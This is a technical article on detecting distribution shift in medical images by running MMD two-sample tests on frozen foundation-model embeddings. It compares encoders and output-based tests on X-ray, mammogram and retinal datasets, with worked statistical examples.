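# Detecting distribution shift in images and text with pretrained foundation-model embeddings

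## How a shift test on embeddings works

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the new data it runs on, such as different patients, another camera, or a disease that has become more common. Models often lose accuracy after such a change, and they rarely give a warning, because a classifier returns an answer for almost any input. Shift detection looks for the change in the data themselves. One method passes the inputs through a foundation model, a separate neural network already trained on a very large collection of images or text, and compares the numbers it outputs with those from a trusted earlier sample.

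*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a hospital that trains a pneumonia predictor on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of its patients have pneumonia. In January, the model flags 5% of patients. The model hasn't changed, so the X-rays must have, and the hospital needs to find out whether the model is still accurate.

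Confirmed diagnoses would settle the question, but the hospital doesn't have them. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, lists the usual reasons: true labels come late, cost money or never come, and in a clinic the model's advice may change the outcome later used to score it. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tests the effect of late labels on a simulated classifier that handles 300 cases a day and whose precision (the share of positive calls that are right) falls from 0.78 to below 0.70. A monitor with instant labels goes off shortly after the decline begins. With labels a week late, it lags by several steps of 1.7 days each. With delays of months or years, which are realistic in mental health care, it never goes off before the simulation ends. Monitoring inputs instead may not help, since monitors that tracked the 22 input variables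 one at a time gave no reliable signal in the same simulation.

There are other ways to work around the missing labels. The same literature review describes a system in which a language model extracts provisional diagnoses from radiologists' reports, though it makes some errors. A hospital can also track what it already records, such as age, sex and scanner model. But *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* found considerable drops in performance on images of poor quality and on patients with additional illnesses, and hospitals may not routinely record either attribute. A hospital can miss such a shift unless it also monitors the images themselves. The FDA, the US agency that oversees medical devices, asked developers in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) how they detect changes in a device's input and output once it is in use.

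### Reference set, window, alarm

The monitor that examines the images works in five steps.

1. The hospital assembles a *reference set*: images on which it has checked the *monitored model* (here the pneumonia classifier) and knows how well it performs.
2. It gathers recent images into a *window*, say the last 500 X-rays, and moves the window forward as new ones come in.
3. An *encoder*, a neural network, turns every image in both sets into an *embedding*, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. Nobody adjusts the encoder to the hospital's data. It stays frozen, so that the same image always gets the same embedding and this month's numbers remain comparable with last year's.
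4. A *two-sample test* computes a distance between the two sets of embeddings, and then the probability that chance alone would produce a distance at least that large if both sets came from one distribution.
5. If that probability falls below a threshold fixed in advance, usually 0.05, the system raises an alarm and somebody looks for the cause.

In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) describe a monitor of this form for clinical images. They estimate that at most 2,000 reference images and a window of 500 are enough to run it.

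A shift test compares groups of images. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) distinguishes such window-level tests from methods that score each image by itself. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) scored single images. They passed 898 chest X-rays from one British hospital trust through RAD-DINO, an encoder that Microsoft trained for chest X-rays, and flagged the 78 whose embeddings lay furthest from the average. Nine in ten of the flagged images had a real fault, such as a badly positioned patient. However, they set the cut-off from the same 898 images, using a rule that flags somewhat under a tenth of any collection, whatever its quality. Such a score finds unusual images but cannot show whether this month's images differ from last month's. A shift may also consist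 entirely of images that are individually unremarkable. If the share of elderly patients doubles, for example, no single X-ray looks out of place.

### Kinds of shift

Write $X$ for the input and $Y$ for the label. The joint distribution of the two factors in two ways,

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y),$$

and the standard definitions each let one factor change and hold its partner fixed.

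*Covariate shift* changes $P(X)$ and keeps $P(Y\mid X)$. The hospital receives a different mix of images, but the probability of each diagnosis for a given image stays the same. *Prevalence shift*, which Lipton and colleagues call label shift, changes $P(Y)$ and keeps $P(X\mid Y)$. Pneumonia becomes more common, but the lungs of patients with and without it look the same as before.

Prevalence shift changes $P(Y\mid X)$, even when the disease looks the same on X-rays. Suppose a finding appears on the X-rays of 80% of pneumonia patients and 2% of other patients. At August's prevalence of 0.1%, a patient with the finding has pneumonia with probability $0.0008/(0.0008+0.01998)$, or about 4%. At January's prevalence of 5%, the probability is 68%. A model that still uses the August probabilities will badly underestimate the chance of pneumonia in January patients with the finding.

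Two further terms describe the real-world causes of these changes in probability. *Acquisition shift* is a change in how the inputs are captured or processed, for instance with a new scanner, camera or tissue stain. *Semantic shift* is a change in what the inputs show or say, such as a new disease, object or topic. Roschewitz and colleagues follow the usual practice of treating acquisition shift as a case of covariate shift, but this is only partly correct. If a new low-dose scanner blurs small nodules, a clear-looking image becomes weaker evidence of a healthy lung, so $P(Y\mid X)$ changes too. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) avoids this problem by representing the patient's real anatomy as a separate variable, $Z$. Acquisition shift is then a change in $P(X\mid Z)$, meaning that the same anatomy produces a different image.

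No monitor of inputs can detect a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ if $P(X)$ stays the same, whatever encoder it uses. The images in the window are then statistically identical to the reference images, but the monitored model may have begun to give wrong answers. *Causality matters in medical imaging* calls this annotation shift, which occurs when two hospitals use different grading scales or when junior doctors take over labelling from senior ones. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses the broader term concept shift, which also covers new diagnostic criteria and clinical guidelines.

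A shift is *harmful* if it lowers the monitored model's performance and *benign* if it does not. The definitions above are not enough to tell whether a given shift is harmful or benign.

### Maximum mean discrepancy and the permutation test

The distance in step 4 is most often the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, for which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give the standard account. It needs a kernel, a function $k(z,z')$ that scores how similar two embeddings are. If the window resembles the reference set, then a window image is about as similar to a reference image as two reference images are to each other. If the window has moved away, similarities across the two sets fall short of similarities within them. MMD measures the shortfall. For $m$ reference embeddings $z_i$ and $n$ window embeddings $z'_j$, the unbiased estimate of its square is

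$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(z_i,z_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(z'_i,z'_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}k(z_i,z'_j).$$

The first term is the average similarity within the reference set, the second is the average within the window, and the third is twice the average between them. The condition $i\neq j$ leaves out each item's similarity to itself, which would inflate the first two terms.

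Take the simplest possible case: each embedding is a single number, and the kernel is linear, meaning $k(a,b)=ab$. Let the reference values be 0, 1, 2 and the window values 2, 3, 4. Within the reference set the three products are 0, 0 and 2, with an average of 2/3. Within the window they are 6, 8 and 12, with an average of 26/3. The nine products between the sets add up to 27, so their average is 3. Hence

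$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{26}{3}-2\cdot 3=\tfrac{10}{3}.$$

With a linear kernel, MMD compares only the means. Here the means are 1 and 3, so their squared distance is 4. The estimate is lower by 2/3 because it subtracts the amount that scatter in small samples would add on average even without a shift.

The permutation test checks whether 10/3 is large by treating the labels "reference" and "window" as interchangeable. It pools the six values, divides them into two groups of three in every possible way, and computes the statistic each time. There are 20 ways (the two 2s count as different observations). Four of them give 10/3, four give 5/9, eight give −10/9 and four give −5/3. The average is exactly zero, as expected from an unbiased estimate when there is no difference. More than half of the values are negative, which is normal for this formula even though it estimates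 a squared distance. The four splits that give 10/3 are the original one, the one that swaps the two 2s, and the mirror images of both, in which the two groups trade labels. So 4 of 20 splits are at least as extreme as the observed one, and $p = 4/20 = 0.2$. The test raises no alarm, although the two sets barely overlap. No six numbers could have set off this alarm, because a split and its mirror image always tie, so the smallest possible $p$ with two groups of three is 2/20, or 0.1.

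The procedure is valid because the pooled observations are exchangeable (every ordering is equally likely) when there is no shift. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) shows that the false-alarm rate therefore stays at or below the chosen level at every sample size. This guarantee no longer holds when observations come in related groups. A mammography exam, for example, usually contains four images of one patient, so Roschewitz and colleagues shuffle whole exams rather than individual images.

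With thousands of images, there are too many splits to check them all, so software draws a random selection. If $b$ of $w$ shuffles give a value at least as large as the observed one, *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) derives $p=(b+1)/(w+1)$ for distinct shuffles, counting the original arrangement as one more. Many programs report $b/w$ instead, which *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) rightly criticizes because it can be exactly zero. A monitor that runs many tests has to use a stricter threshold (the Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests), but a spurious zero counts as significant however strict the threshold is.

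In practice, the test replaces the linear kernel with a Gaussian one, $k(z,z')=\exp(-\lVert z-z'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, whose width $\sigma$ is commonly set to the median distance between the embeddings. Gretton and colleagues explain the advantage. Under a linear kernel, reference values of 0, 1, 2 and window values of −4, 1, 6 have the same mean, so their underlying MMD is zero. A quadratic kernel also detects the difference in spread, but it cannot distinguish two distributions that have the same mean and variance and differ only in their tails. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, meaning that MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

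### P-values and the size of a shift

A small p-value means that chance is a poor explanation of the difference, not that the difference is large. Suppose each side had six observations in the same pattern, with 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 on one side and 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 on the other. The means stay the same and the estimated MMD² rises only slightly, from 3.33 to 3.73. But only 12 of the 924 possible splits are now as extreme, so $p$ drops from 0.2 to 0.013. With a large enough window, almost any trivial difference between January and August will become statistically significant.

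MMD² is a better guide than $p$ to the size of a shift, but its units are arbitrary. Multiplying all the values in the example by ten increases MMD² a hundredfold and leaves $p$ at 0.2. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) notes that doubling the kernel also doubles MMD², so a larger value may reflect only a change of units. Values from two different encoders are therefore not directly comparable. A hospital can instead fix the encoder and the kernel, and compare this week's value with those from past weeks in which the monitored model is known to have worked.

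Even a real and sizeable shift can be harmless. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran shift tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that thousands of researchers have used, believing its training and test sets to be a random split. The tests detected a shift between the two sets. It came from the digit 6, which leans slightly to the right in the training set, and a direct comparison of the training and test sixes gave a p-value of $2.7\times10^{-10}$. The lean does not affect a classifier, and the study's check for harm found none.

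A hospital that tests one window a week at the 0.05 level should also expect two or three false alarms a year by chance if nothing has changed.

### Testing the outputs

The hospital can also test for shift without an encoder, by comparing the monitored model's predictions on the reference set with its predictions on the window. This *output-based test* has a neat justification for prevalence shift. Lipton and colleagues call it *black box shift detection* because it needs no access to the model's internals.

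Let the model have a true-positive rate $a$ and a false-positive rate $b$, and let $\pi$ be the prevalence. The share of patients it flags is then

$$r = a\pi + b(1-\pi).$$

Prevalence shift keeps $P(X\mid Y)$ fixed, and the prediction depends on the patient's condition only through the image, so $a$ and $b$ stay fixed too. If $a\neq b$, the flagged share $r$ therefore changes exactly when the prevalence $\pi$ changes. With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.05$, for example, a rise in prevalence from 10% to 20% raises the flagged share from 13.5% to 22%. For more than two classes, the model's confusion matrix (the table of predicted against true labels) must be invertible, and every disease in the window must also occur in the reference data. The model can be biased or mediocre as long as it responds differently to different classes.

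The test's weakness is its premise. If prevalence stays at 10% and a new scanner pushes the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%, the flagged share also rises to 22%, and the hospital can't tell from the outputs alone whether it has an outbreak or a faulty machine. A scanner may also change every image without changing the predictions, in which case the test misses the change. The version now in common use, from Rabanser and colleagues, compares the predicted probabilities class by class with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and applies the Bonferroni correction across classes.

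For a test on embeddings, prevalence shift is the hard case. Two mixtures of the same sick and healthy patients that differ only in proportion have

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = (\Delta\pi)^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(\text{sick},\text{healthy}),$$

whatever the kernel. When prevalence rises from 10% to 20%, $\Delta\pi$ is 0.1, and the test has one hundredth of the squared distance between sick and healthy to work with. That distance may be small to begin with if the encoder has no special regard for the disease.

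### Why a separate encoder

MMD works on any list of numbers, so one could apply it directly to pixels. *Cross-Camera Cow Identification via Disentangled Representation Learning* (2026) ran MMD on raw pixels from several farm cameras, and the test rejected equality for every pair, but different cameras in different places produce a very large shift. Similarity between pixels is generally a poor guide to similarity between pictures. Moving a chest X-ray a few millimetres to the left changes thousands of pixels but nothing of interest. This variation swamps small shifts, and kernel tests also lose power as the number of dimensions grows. Rabanser and colleagues simulated noise, rotations, missing classes and other changes in two collections of small images. With windows of 100 images, the kernel test detected 28% of these shifts on raw pixels and 43% after a small network had reduced each image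 to 32 numbers. The network was untrained, with random weights, so some of the gain comes from having fewer numbers to compare.

The other candidate is the monitored model itself, whose inner layers already turn each image into a list of numbers. The model's predictions depend on the image only through those numbers, so a shift that leaves their distribution unchanged cannot change the distribution of the predictions, and an alarm about such a shift might seem to waste the radiologist's time. But the shift can still lower accuracy, which also depends on the labels. If a new disease appears and the model maps it to the same numbers as healthy lungs, the predictions look normal, but every patient with the disease gets a wrong answer. Training on one task gives a network no reason to keep information that doesn't help with that task, so a monitor that relies on the same network shares its blind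 spots. Roschewitz and colleagues make this objection and prefer encoders from outside the task.

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that the choice of representation can change the test result for the same two samples.

Running a two-sample test on a reduced representation dates, in this form, from the late 2010s. *Failing Loudly* compared a range of representations under one protocol, and the output-based test performed best overall. In *Two-sample Testing Using Deep Learning*, Kirchler, Khorasani and colleagues (2019) contributed the idea of training a network on a different, related dataset and comparing the average activations of its last hidden layer. On audio, photographs and brain scans, their tests missed real differences less often than rival methods, by up to 35 percentage points. They show theoretically that such a test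 will find a difference, given enough data, if the related dataset is close enough to the one under test. They don't explain how to judge what is close enough, and this is still an open problem for anyone using a pretrained encoder. They also note that for a fixed network, comparing averages can miss some differences, for the same reason that the linear kernel above missed a change in spread.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, instead trained the kernel itself to separate the two samples. This makes the test more powerful and, in principle, lets it adapt to whatever shift is present. But the kernel must be retrained for every window, which Roschewitz and colleagues consider impractical for continuous monitoring. A frozen encoder runs once per image, and all the shuffles reuse the same table of similarities.

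### What different encoders keep

An encoder compresses its input, for example from the millions of pixels in a chest X-ray to an embedding of perhaps a thousand numbers. The encoder's training task determines which information the embedding keeps.

| Family | Training task | What the task rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Predict labels that people have supplied, such as the object in a photograph | Whatever separates the labelled classes |
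| Contrastive self-supervised | Recognise two altered copies of one image among copies of many others | Whatever marks out the individual image and survives the alterations |
| Masked autoencoder | Fill in hidden patches of an image | Texture, edges and layout from which the missing pixels follow |
| Vision-language | Match images with their captions | What people mention in captions |
| Text encoder | Predict hidden words, or match passages of related meaning | Topic and meaning, with style and spelling as far as they help |

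A standard supervised encoder is a network trained to classify everyday photographs from the ImageNet collection. SimCLR is a well-known contrastive method that alters images in ways such as cropping them and changing their colours. RETFound is a masked autoencoder trained on a large set of retinal photographs. CLIP, from OpenAI, is the best-known vision-language encoder.

*Domain-specific* describes an encoder's training data, not its training task, so these encoders can fall into any of the table's categories. RETFound and RAD-DINO are examples. A network trained only on chest X-rays can use all its capacity to represent differences between them, whereas one trained on photographs has to represent differences between objects such as dogs and lorries. Whether this focus improves shift detection has to be tested, and the comparison by Roschewitz and colleagues did not bear out the expectation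 that it would.

The last column may understate what an embedding contains, because it lists only the information that training rewards a network for keeping. Networks also keep a good deal of other information, because discarding it has to be learned too. A supervised encoder, for example, may well retain traces of the camera that its labels never required.

### A test registers only what the encoder keeps

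A test on embeddings cannot recover information that the encoder discards. To prove this, let $e$ be the encoder, $P$ the distribution of reference images and $Q$ the distribution of window images. Suppose that $e(X)$ has the same distribution $R$ whether $X$ comes from $P$ or from $Q$. Any test on embeddings is a rule that takes $m$ reference embeddings, $n$ window embeddings and possibly some random shuffles, and returns "alarm" or "no alarm".

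If the images have shifted from $P$ to $Q$, the rule operates on $m+n$ independent draws from $R$. If nothing has shifted and the window still comes from $P$, the rule operates on $m+n$ independent draws from $R$. The two situations supply it with data of the same distribution, so the probability of an alarm is the same in both. A test with a false-alarm rate of 5% therefore goes off 5% of the time when the shift is real, which is to say by accident. The sizes $m$ and $n$ play no part in the argument, and a million more images would not help. ∎

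Suppose each image has two pixels and the encoder adds them. If every reference image is (1, 3) and every window image is (2, 2), the pixels of a single image are enough to tell which set it came from. But every embedding is 4, so a test on the embeddings can't detect the shift.

The data-processing inequality from information theory extends this from total loss to partial loss. It states that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. An ideal test therefore can never tell two sets of embeddings apart more easily than the two sets of images behind them. Each later processing step can lose more information. Luis and colleagues reduced their embeddings to 27 components, which held 88% of the variance, and a shift confined to the remaining 12% would have left their scores unchanged. A characteristic kernel can distinguish any two different distributions of embeddings,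 but it cannot recover information about the images that the embeddings have lost.

With unlimited data, an ideal test would do best on raw pixels. With 500 images, most of the information in the pixels is noise for this purpose. An encoder that drops the noise and keeps the shift makes a real test stronger, even though it lowers the best performance an ideal test could reach. Apart from false alarms, a difference between embeddings proves a difference between inputs, because a frozen encoder cannot create one. Failing to detect a difference is only weak evidence that the inputs match, because the encoder may have dropped the shift too.

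Rabanser and colleagues knew that a test could miss shifts in this way. They called such cases trivial to construct, but guessed that they would be exceedingly unlikely without an adversary. That seems a fair guess for a random projection, or for an encoder trained with no shift in mind. It is less reassuring for an encoder trained to give an image and its recoloured copy the same embedding, because such training is meant to keep the embeddings unchanged when colours shift.

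## Five encoders compared on X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs

The encoder's effect on shift detection can be measured by keeping the test fixed, swapping the encoder, and counting how often each version detects a shift of known size. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) did this with chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis*.

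The images come from four collections. PadChest, from Spain, and the RSNA Pneumonia Detection set contain chest X-rays, and the monitored model on both detects pneumonia. EMBED contains American mammograms from six scanners, and its model classifies breast density into four categories. RETINA pools retinal photographs from the United States, India and France, taken with high-quality scanners or phones. Its model detects diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes.

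The team produced the shifts by resampling. To simulate a clinic with fewer women, for example, they drew a window of images from the same collection but picked images of women less often. They drew 200 windows for each combination of shift and window size, with sizes ranging from 100 to 1,000 images. The detection rate is the share of those windows that set off the alarm. With 200 draws, a rate of 65% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so small gaps between encoders may be due to chance.

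They compared five encoders, all built on ResNet-50, a standard image network:

- one with random weights and no training at all;
- one trained on ImageNet's labels;
- the monitored model's own encoder;
- one trained by SimCLR on ImageNet photographs, without labels;
- one trained by SimCLR on the same kind of medical image that it would monitor.

The retinal comparison also included RETFound. Everything after the encoder stayed the same. The software reduced each embedding to 32 principal components (the 32 directions in which the embeddings vary most), then applied MMD with a Gaussian kernel and a permutation test. The output-based test was also run for comparison.

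### Which shifts each test detected

Embeddings and outputs failed on different shifts. Roschewitz and colleagues gave their reviewers these detection rates for PadChest, with windows of 1,000 images:

| Simulated shift | Output-based test | MMD on self-supervised ImageNet embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia up from 4% to 20% | 100% | 65% |
| Women down from 51% to 25% | 5% | 100% |
| Philips scans down from 42% to 25% | 75% | 100% |
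| Average | 60% | 88% |

A test at the 0.05 level gives a detection rate of 5% when nothing has changed, so the 5% in the second row means the output-based test did no better than chance at detecting that half the women were missing. On mammograms, it also detected only 25% of scanner shifts with 250 exams (1,000 images), while MMD detected at least 80% with every encoder except the random one. The output-based test did better than MMD on prevalence shift. Averaged over the collections, MMD detected fewer than half of these shifts even with the largest windows.

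The missing women may still matter to the hospital, because accuracy can change while the distribution of predictions stays the same. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) cites earlier work in which chest X-ray classifiers missed disease more often in female patients. With such a model, a change in the share of women changes the number of missed cases, and the output-based test may not detect this.

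The table also allows a rough comparison of how far apart the encoder places different groups of X-rays. The earlier formula for prevalence shift applies to any two groups. When their proportions change by $\Delta$, MMD² is $\Delta^2$ times the squared distance between them. The share of Philips scans fell by 17 points and pneumonia rose by 16, so $\Delta^2$ is nearly the same (0.029 and 0.026). Yet MMD detected every scanner shift and only 65% of the prevalence shifts. The encoder must therefore place X-rays from the two scanners further apart than X-rays with and without pneumonia. That is plausible for a network that was not trained to detect pneumonia, since the scanner affects the whole image while the disease affects part of the lungs.

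Embeddings of a whole image may also lose small findings altogether. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, inserted tiny patches of noise, blur or texture into chest X-rays and trained a linear classifier to tell altered images from clean ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored between 0.500 and 0.524 on whole-image embeddings from five frozen encoders, and close to 1 on embeddings of the affected region alone. A self-supervised ResNet-50 failed in the same way. The link to prevalence shift is a conjecture, and it can be only part of the explanation, because pneumonia often clouds a large area and breast density is a property of the whole breast.

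### The monitored model's own embeddings

The monitored model's encoder did poorly on the subtler shifts, though it is convenient because the hospital already runs it on every image. When the share of women in the RSNA X-rays fell from 44% to 25%, neither this encoder nor the one trained on ImageNet labels reliably detected the change, even with large windows. The two self-supervised encoders detected 85% of the sex shifts on average with 250 images, and all of them with 1,000.

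Roschewitz and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of training on one task, and point out that a self-supervised encoder's embedding also contains information about the patient's sex and the scanner. Their explanation makes sense for the monitored model, because training on labels rewards a network for giving images with the same label similar embeddings, so images of healthy women and healthy men end up with similar embeddings.

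The encoder trained on ImageNet labels also failed, even though it had never learned anything about pneumonia, so independence from the monitored model is not enough. Both weak encoders learned from labels, which is evidence against supervised training more generally.

Either network may still have encoded the patient's sex. Reducing an embedding to 32 principal components keeps the directions of greatest variation. In a network trained on labels, those are likely to be the directions that separate the labels, so a faint trace of sex could be lost. Even if it survived, MMD would give it little weight among larger differences. A linear classifier can do much better with a faint trace because it learns from labeled examples which combination of numbers to use. Askari and Golnari used such classifiers to recover demographic attributes from general and radiology encoders, but an attribute that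 a classifier can recover may still be too weak for MMD to detect a change in its frequency. One could test whether the trace was lost in the reduction or missed by MMD by training a classifier to predict sex from the monitored model's embeddings before and after the reduction.

Supervised embeddings can still detect some shifts. On mammograms, both supervised encoders passed the 80% mark for scanner shifts at 250 exams. They are weaker with small windows and subtle changes, which is also when a monitor is most useful, since somebody would probably notice a large change anyway.

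### Pretraining on photographs or on medical images

The fourth and fifth encoders share a design and a training method, but one was trained on everyday photographs and the other on medical images. The encoder trained on everyday photographs did at least as well, and was sometimes better on PadChest and EMBED, mainly with subtle shifts and small windows. On the retinal photographs, the self-supervised encoders, including RETFound, did not differ significantly.

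The tie on retinal photographs is weak evidence because the task was too easy to separate good encoders. The simulated shift changed the mix of images from three countries, which had different patients and very different cameras, and the full procedure detected and correctly identified it every time with just 250 images. RETFound also differs from the SimCLR encoders in architecture, training method and training data, so even a clear gap would have been hard to interpret.

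The X-ray and mammogram results are more informative, and Roschewitz and colleagues call them perhaps surprising. One possible reason is that a network trained only on mammograms has learned to disregard differences between scanners, if SimCLR's alterations happen to resemble them. The detection rates show that both encoders still retain some trace of the scanner. The practical benefit for a hospital is considerable, because it can download a general encoder and start monitoring without training its own.

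### The combined detector

Output-based and embedding-based tests fail on different shifts, so Roschewitz and colleagues combine them in a detector called Duo. It runs the output-based test alongside an MMD test on self-supervised ImageNet embeddings. With $C$ classes, the output-based test gives $C$ p-values and the MMD test gives one. Duo applies a Bonferroni correction, raising an alarm if any p-value falls below $0.05/(C+1)$.

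The threshold is 0.01 for the four classes of breast density and about 0.017 for pneumonia. The pneumonia threshold is stricter than necessary because the probabilities of pneumonia and no pneumonia add up to one, so the two output p-values are always identical and the correction counts the same test twice.

The stricter threshold makes the combined detector somewhat less sensitive. If MMD gives a p-value of 0.03 for a new scanner and the test on the outputs finds no shift, MMD alone would raise an alarm but the combined detector would not. A reviewer objected that one of the single tests beat the combination in several cases. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that they meant the combination's average detection rate over all shifts, which was close to 100% on PadChest with 1,000 images. The average is a reasonable standard for a monitor because a hospital cannot know beforehand which shift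 it will face. With 1,000 images, the combined detector had a detection rate above 80% for nearly every shift across the four collections.

The false alarm rate stayed near 5% except on mammograms, where the output-based test, and therefore the combined test, raised somewhat too many false alarms. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute this to chance differences in small samples with very unequal classes. This explanation is not fully convincing, because a valid test already allows for chance differences. Another possible cause is the grouping of images by exam. The permutation test shuffles whole exams, but an output-based test that treated an exam's four images as independent would overstate the evidence for a shift.

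### Putting a name to the shift

The right repair depends on what has changed, which an alarm from the combined detector does not show. A model's probabilities are *calibrated* if, for example, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% probability of disease actually have it. After a change in prevalence, a simple correction can recalibrate them without retraining the model. Roschewitz and colleagues tried such a correction on PadChest. When the prevalence of pneumonia rose from 3% to 20%, the correction estimated the new prevalence accurately and restored calibration. When they instead raised the share of Philips scans from 40% to 90%, it made calibration much worse. It also failed when both changes happened together.

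Their procedure for telling these cases apart starts after the alarm:

1. Estimate the prevalence in the window from the monitored model's outputs.
2. Resample the labelled reference set so that it has the same prevalence.
3. Compare the embeddings of the adjusted reference set with those of the window. If the difference is no longer significant, the verdict is prevalence shift.
4. If it is still significant, there is a covariate shift, and the output-based test decides whether prevalence has changed as well. If the outputs differed before the adjustment and no longer do, the verdict is a mixed shift. Otherwise it is covariate shift alone.

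For the first step they use a published estimator called class probability matching with calibrated networks. A simpler estimator shows the idea. Take again the model that flags 90% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones, with a prevalence of 10% in the reference set. If it flags 22% of the window, the estimated prevalence is

$$\hat\pi=\frac{0.22-0.05}{0.90-0.05}=0.20.$$

If the cause is an outbreak, this estimate is right. Resampling the reference set to 20% sick patients makes its embeddings match the window's, so the procedure correctly reports prevalence shift.

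If the cause is instead a new scanner that produces more false positives, the estimated prevalence is still 20%, although the true prevalence has stayed at 10%. The embeddings still differ after the adjustment because the scanner is different, so the procedure correctly finds a covariate shift. In the fourth step, however, the adjusted reference set has a flagged share of 22%, the same as the window's, because the first step chose the prevalence to make the two shares match. A comparison of flagged shares alone would therefore classify every such scanner change as a mixed shift.

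The real procedure is less prone to this error because it compares the whole distribution of predicted probabilities. Extra sick patients add scores like those of other sick patients, whereas a scanner that pushes some healthy patients just over the threshold produces a different pattern. The output-based test can detect the difference if the window is large enough. It still gives the wrong answer if the scanner changes the scores in the way an outbreak would. It can also make the opposite error. If a new scanner and an outbreak arrive together and the scanner distorts the scores, no choice of prevalence will make the outputs match, and the procedure will report only a covariate shift.

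A third error is the most troublesome for a monitor based on embeddings. If a new scanner changes the predictions but the encoder is insensitive to the change in the images, the outputs show a shift, the embeddings show no difference, and the procedure reports prevalence shift. The hospital would then apply the correction that did such damage in the PadChest experiment. This error arises because the third step treats a non-significant difference as proof that nothing else has changed, although an insensitive encoder or a small window can easily miss a change.

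With 500 images, the procedure named 85% of prevalence shifts correctly, and with 1,000 images 95%. It named 89% of scanner and site shifts with 500 images (250 exams for mammograms). Mixed shifts are harder, and results varied at 1,000 images:

| Mixed shift | Correctly named |
|---|---|
| Site and prevalence, RETINA | 100% |
| Sex and prevalence, RSNA | 97% |
| Scanner and prevalence, EMBED | 79% |
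| Scanner and prevalence, PadChest | 77% |
| Sex and prevalence, PadChest | 75% |

In the conference version of the study, which leaves out the RSNA images, Roschewitz and colleagues report averages of 91% for prevalence shifts, 87% for covariate shifts and 75% for mixed shifts at about 500 images.

Some of these results fit the argument that the fourth step should work best when the covariate shift doesn't change the model's outputs. Sex barely affects the outputs of the pneumonia model, and the RSNA result is nearly perfect. Scanners do affect them on PadChest, and the rate is lower. But the 75% for sex and prevalence on PadChest doesn't fit, and a shortage of sick patients may partly explain it. At a prevalence of 4%, a reference set of 2,000 images has about 80 with pneumonia, so raising the prevalence to 20% means either discarding four-fifths of the images or using the sick ones several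 times.

All these rates come from simulated shifts. Each window was a different mixture of images from the collection that also supplied the reference set, with one or two proportions deliberately changed. In a real hospital, a new scanner may arrive together with a new clinic, new patients and new staff. The retinal simulation comes closer to this. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure cannot separate a change in the patients from a change in image acquisition. In the retinal simulation, it detects covariate shift when the mix of American, Indian and French photographs changes, but someone still has to find out whether the cameras or the patients caused it. The researchers suggest adding recorded information such as age and sex, where a hospital has it.

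A reviewer raised the more basic doubt that some changes might not affect the embeddings at all. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that every self-supervised encoder beat the supervised ones on covariate shifts. This supports choosing a self-supervised encoder, but it doesn't answer the reviewer. They simulated changes in sex, scanner and site, and high detection rates on these are little evidence that the embeddings would reflect other changes.

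### Poor results for MMD on other retinal photographs

*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, published a few months earlier by Lisa Koch, Christian Baumgartner and Philipp Berens, reported a much less favourable result for MMD. The study used 130,486 retinal photographs from California and a model that grades diabetic retinopathy. It compared the output-based test, an MMD test and a *domain classifier*, which is a network trained to tell reference images from window images. If the network does better than chance on images it has not seen in training, the two sets differ.

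Their windows contained one group only, such as patients with additional illnesses, images of merely adequate quality, or women. With 1,000 training images and windows of 500, the detection rates were as follows:

| Window contains only | Domain classifier, 512 × 512 pixels | Domain classifier, 96 × 96 pixels | MMD, 96 × 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with additional illnesses | 100% | 100% | 100% |
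| Images of adequate quality | 100% | 98% | 42% |
| Women | 4% | 7% | 18% |

The output-based test also did better than MMD on some shifts in this study, but not on all of them. With only 100 images, it detected the patients with additional illnesses every time, while MMD detected them 40% of the time. This fits the X-ray results, where outputs responded to shifts that affected the model's task. The retinopathy model evidently behaves differently on these patients, since it found 82% of their cases that needed referral, compared with 58% among other patients. Neither test could detect a shift in patients' sex or a window containing only Latin American patients.

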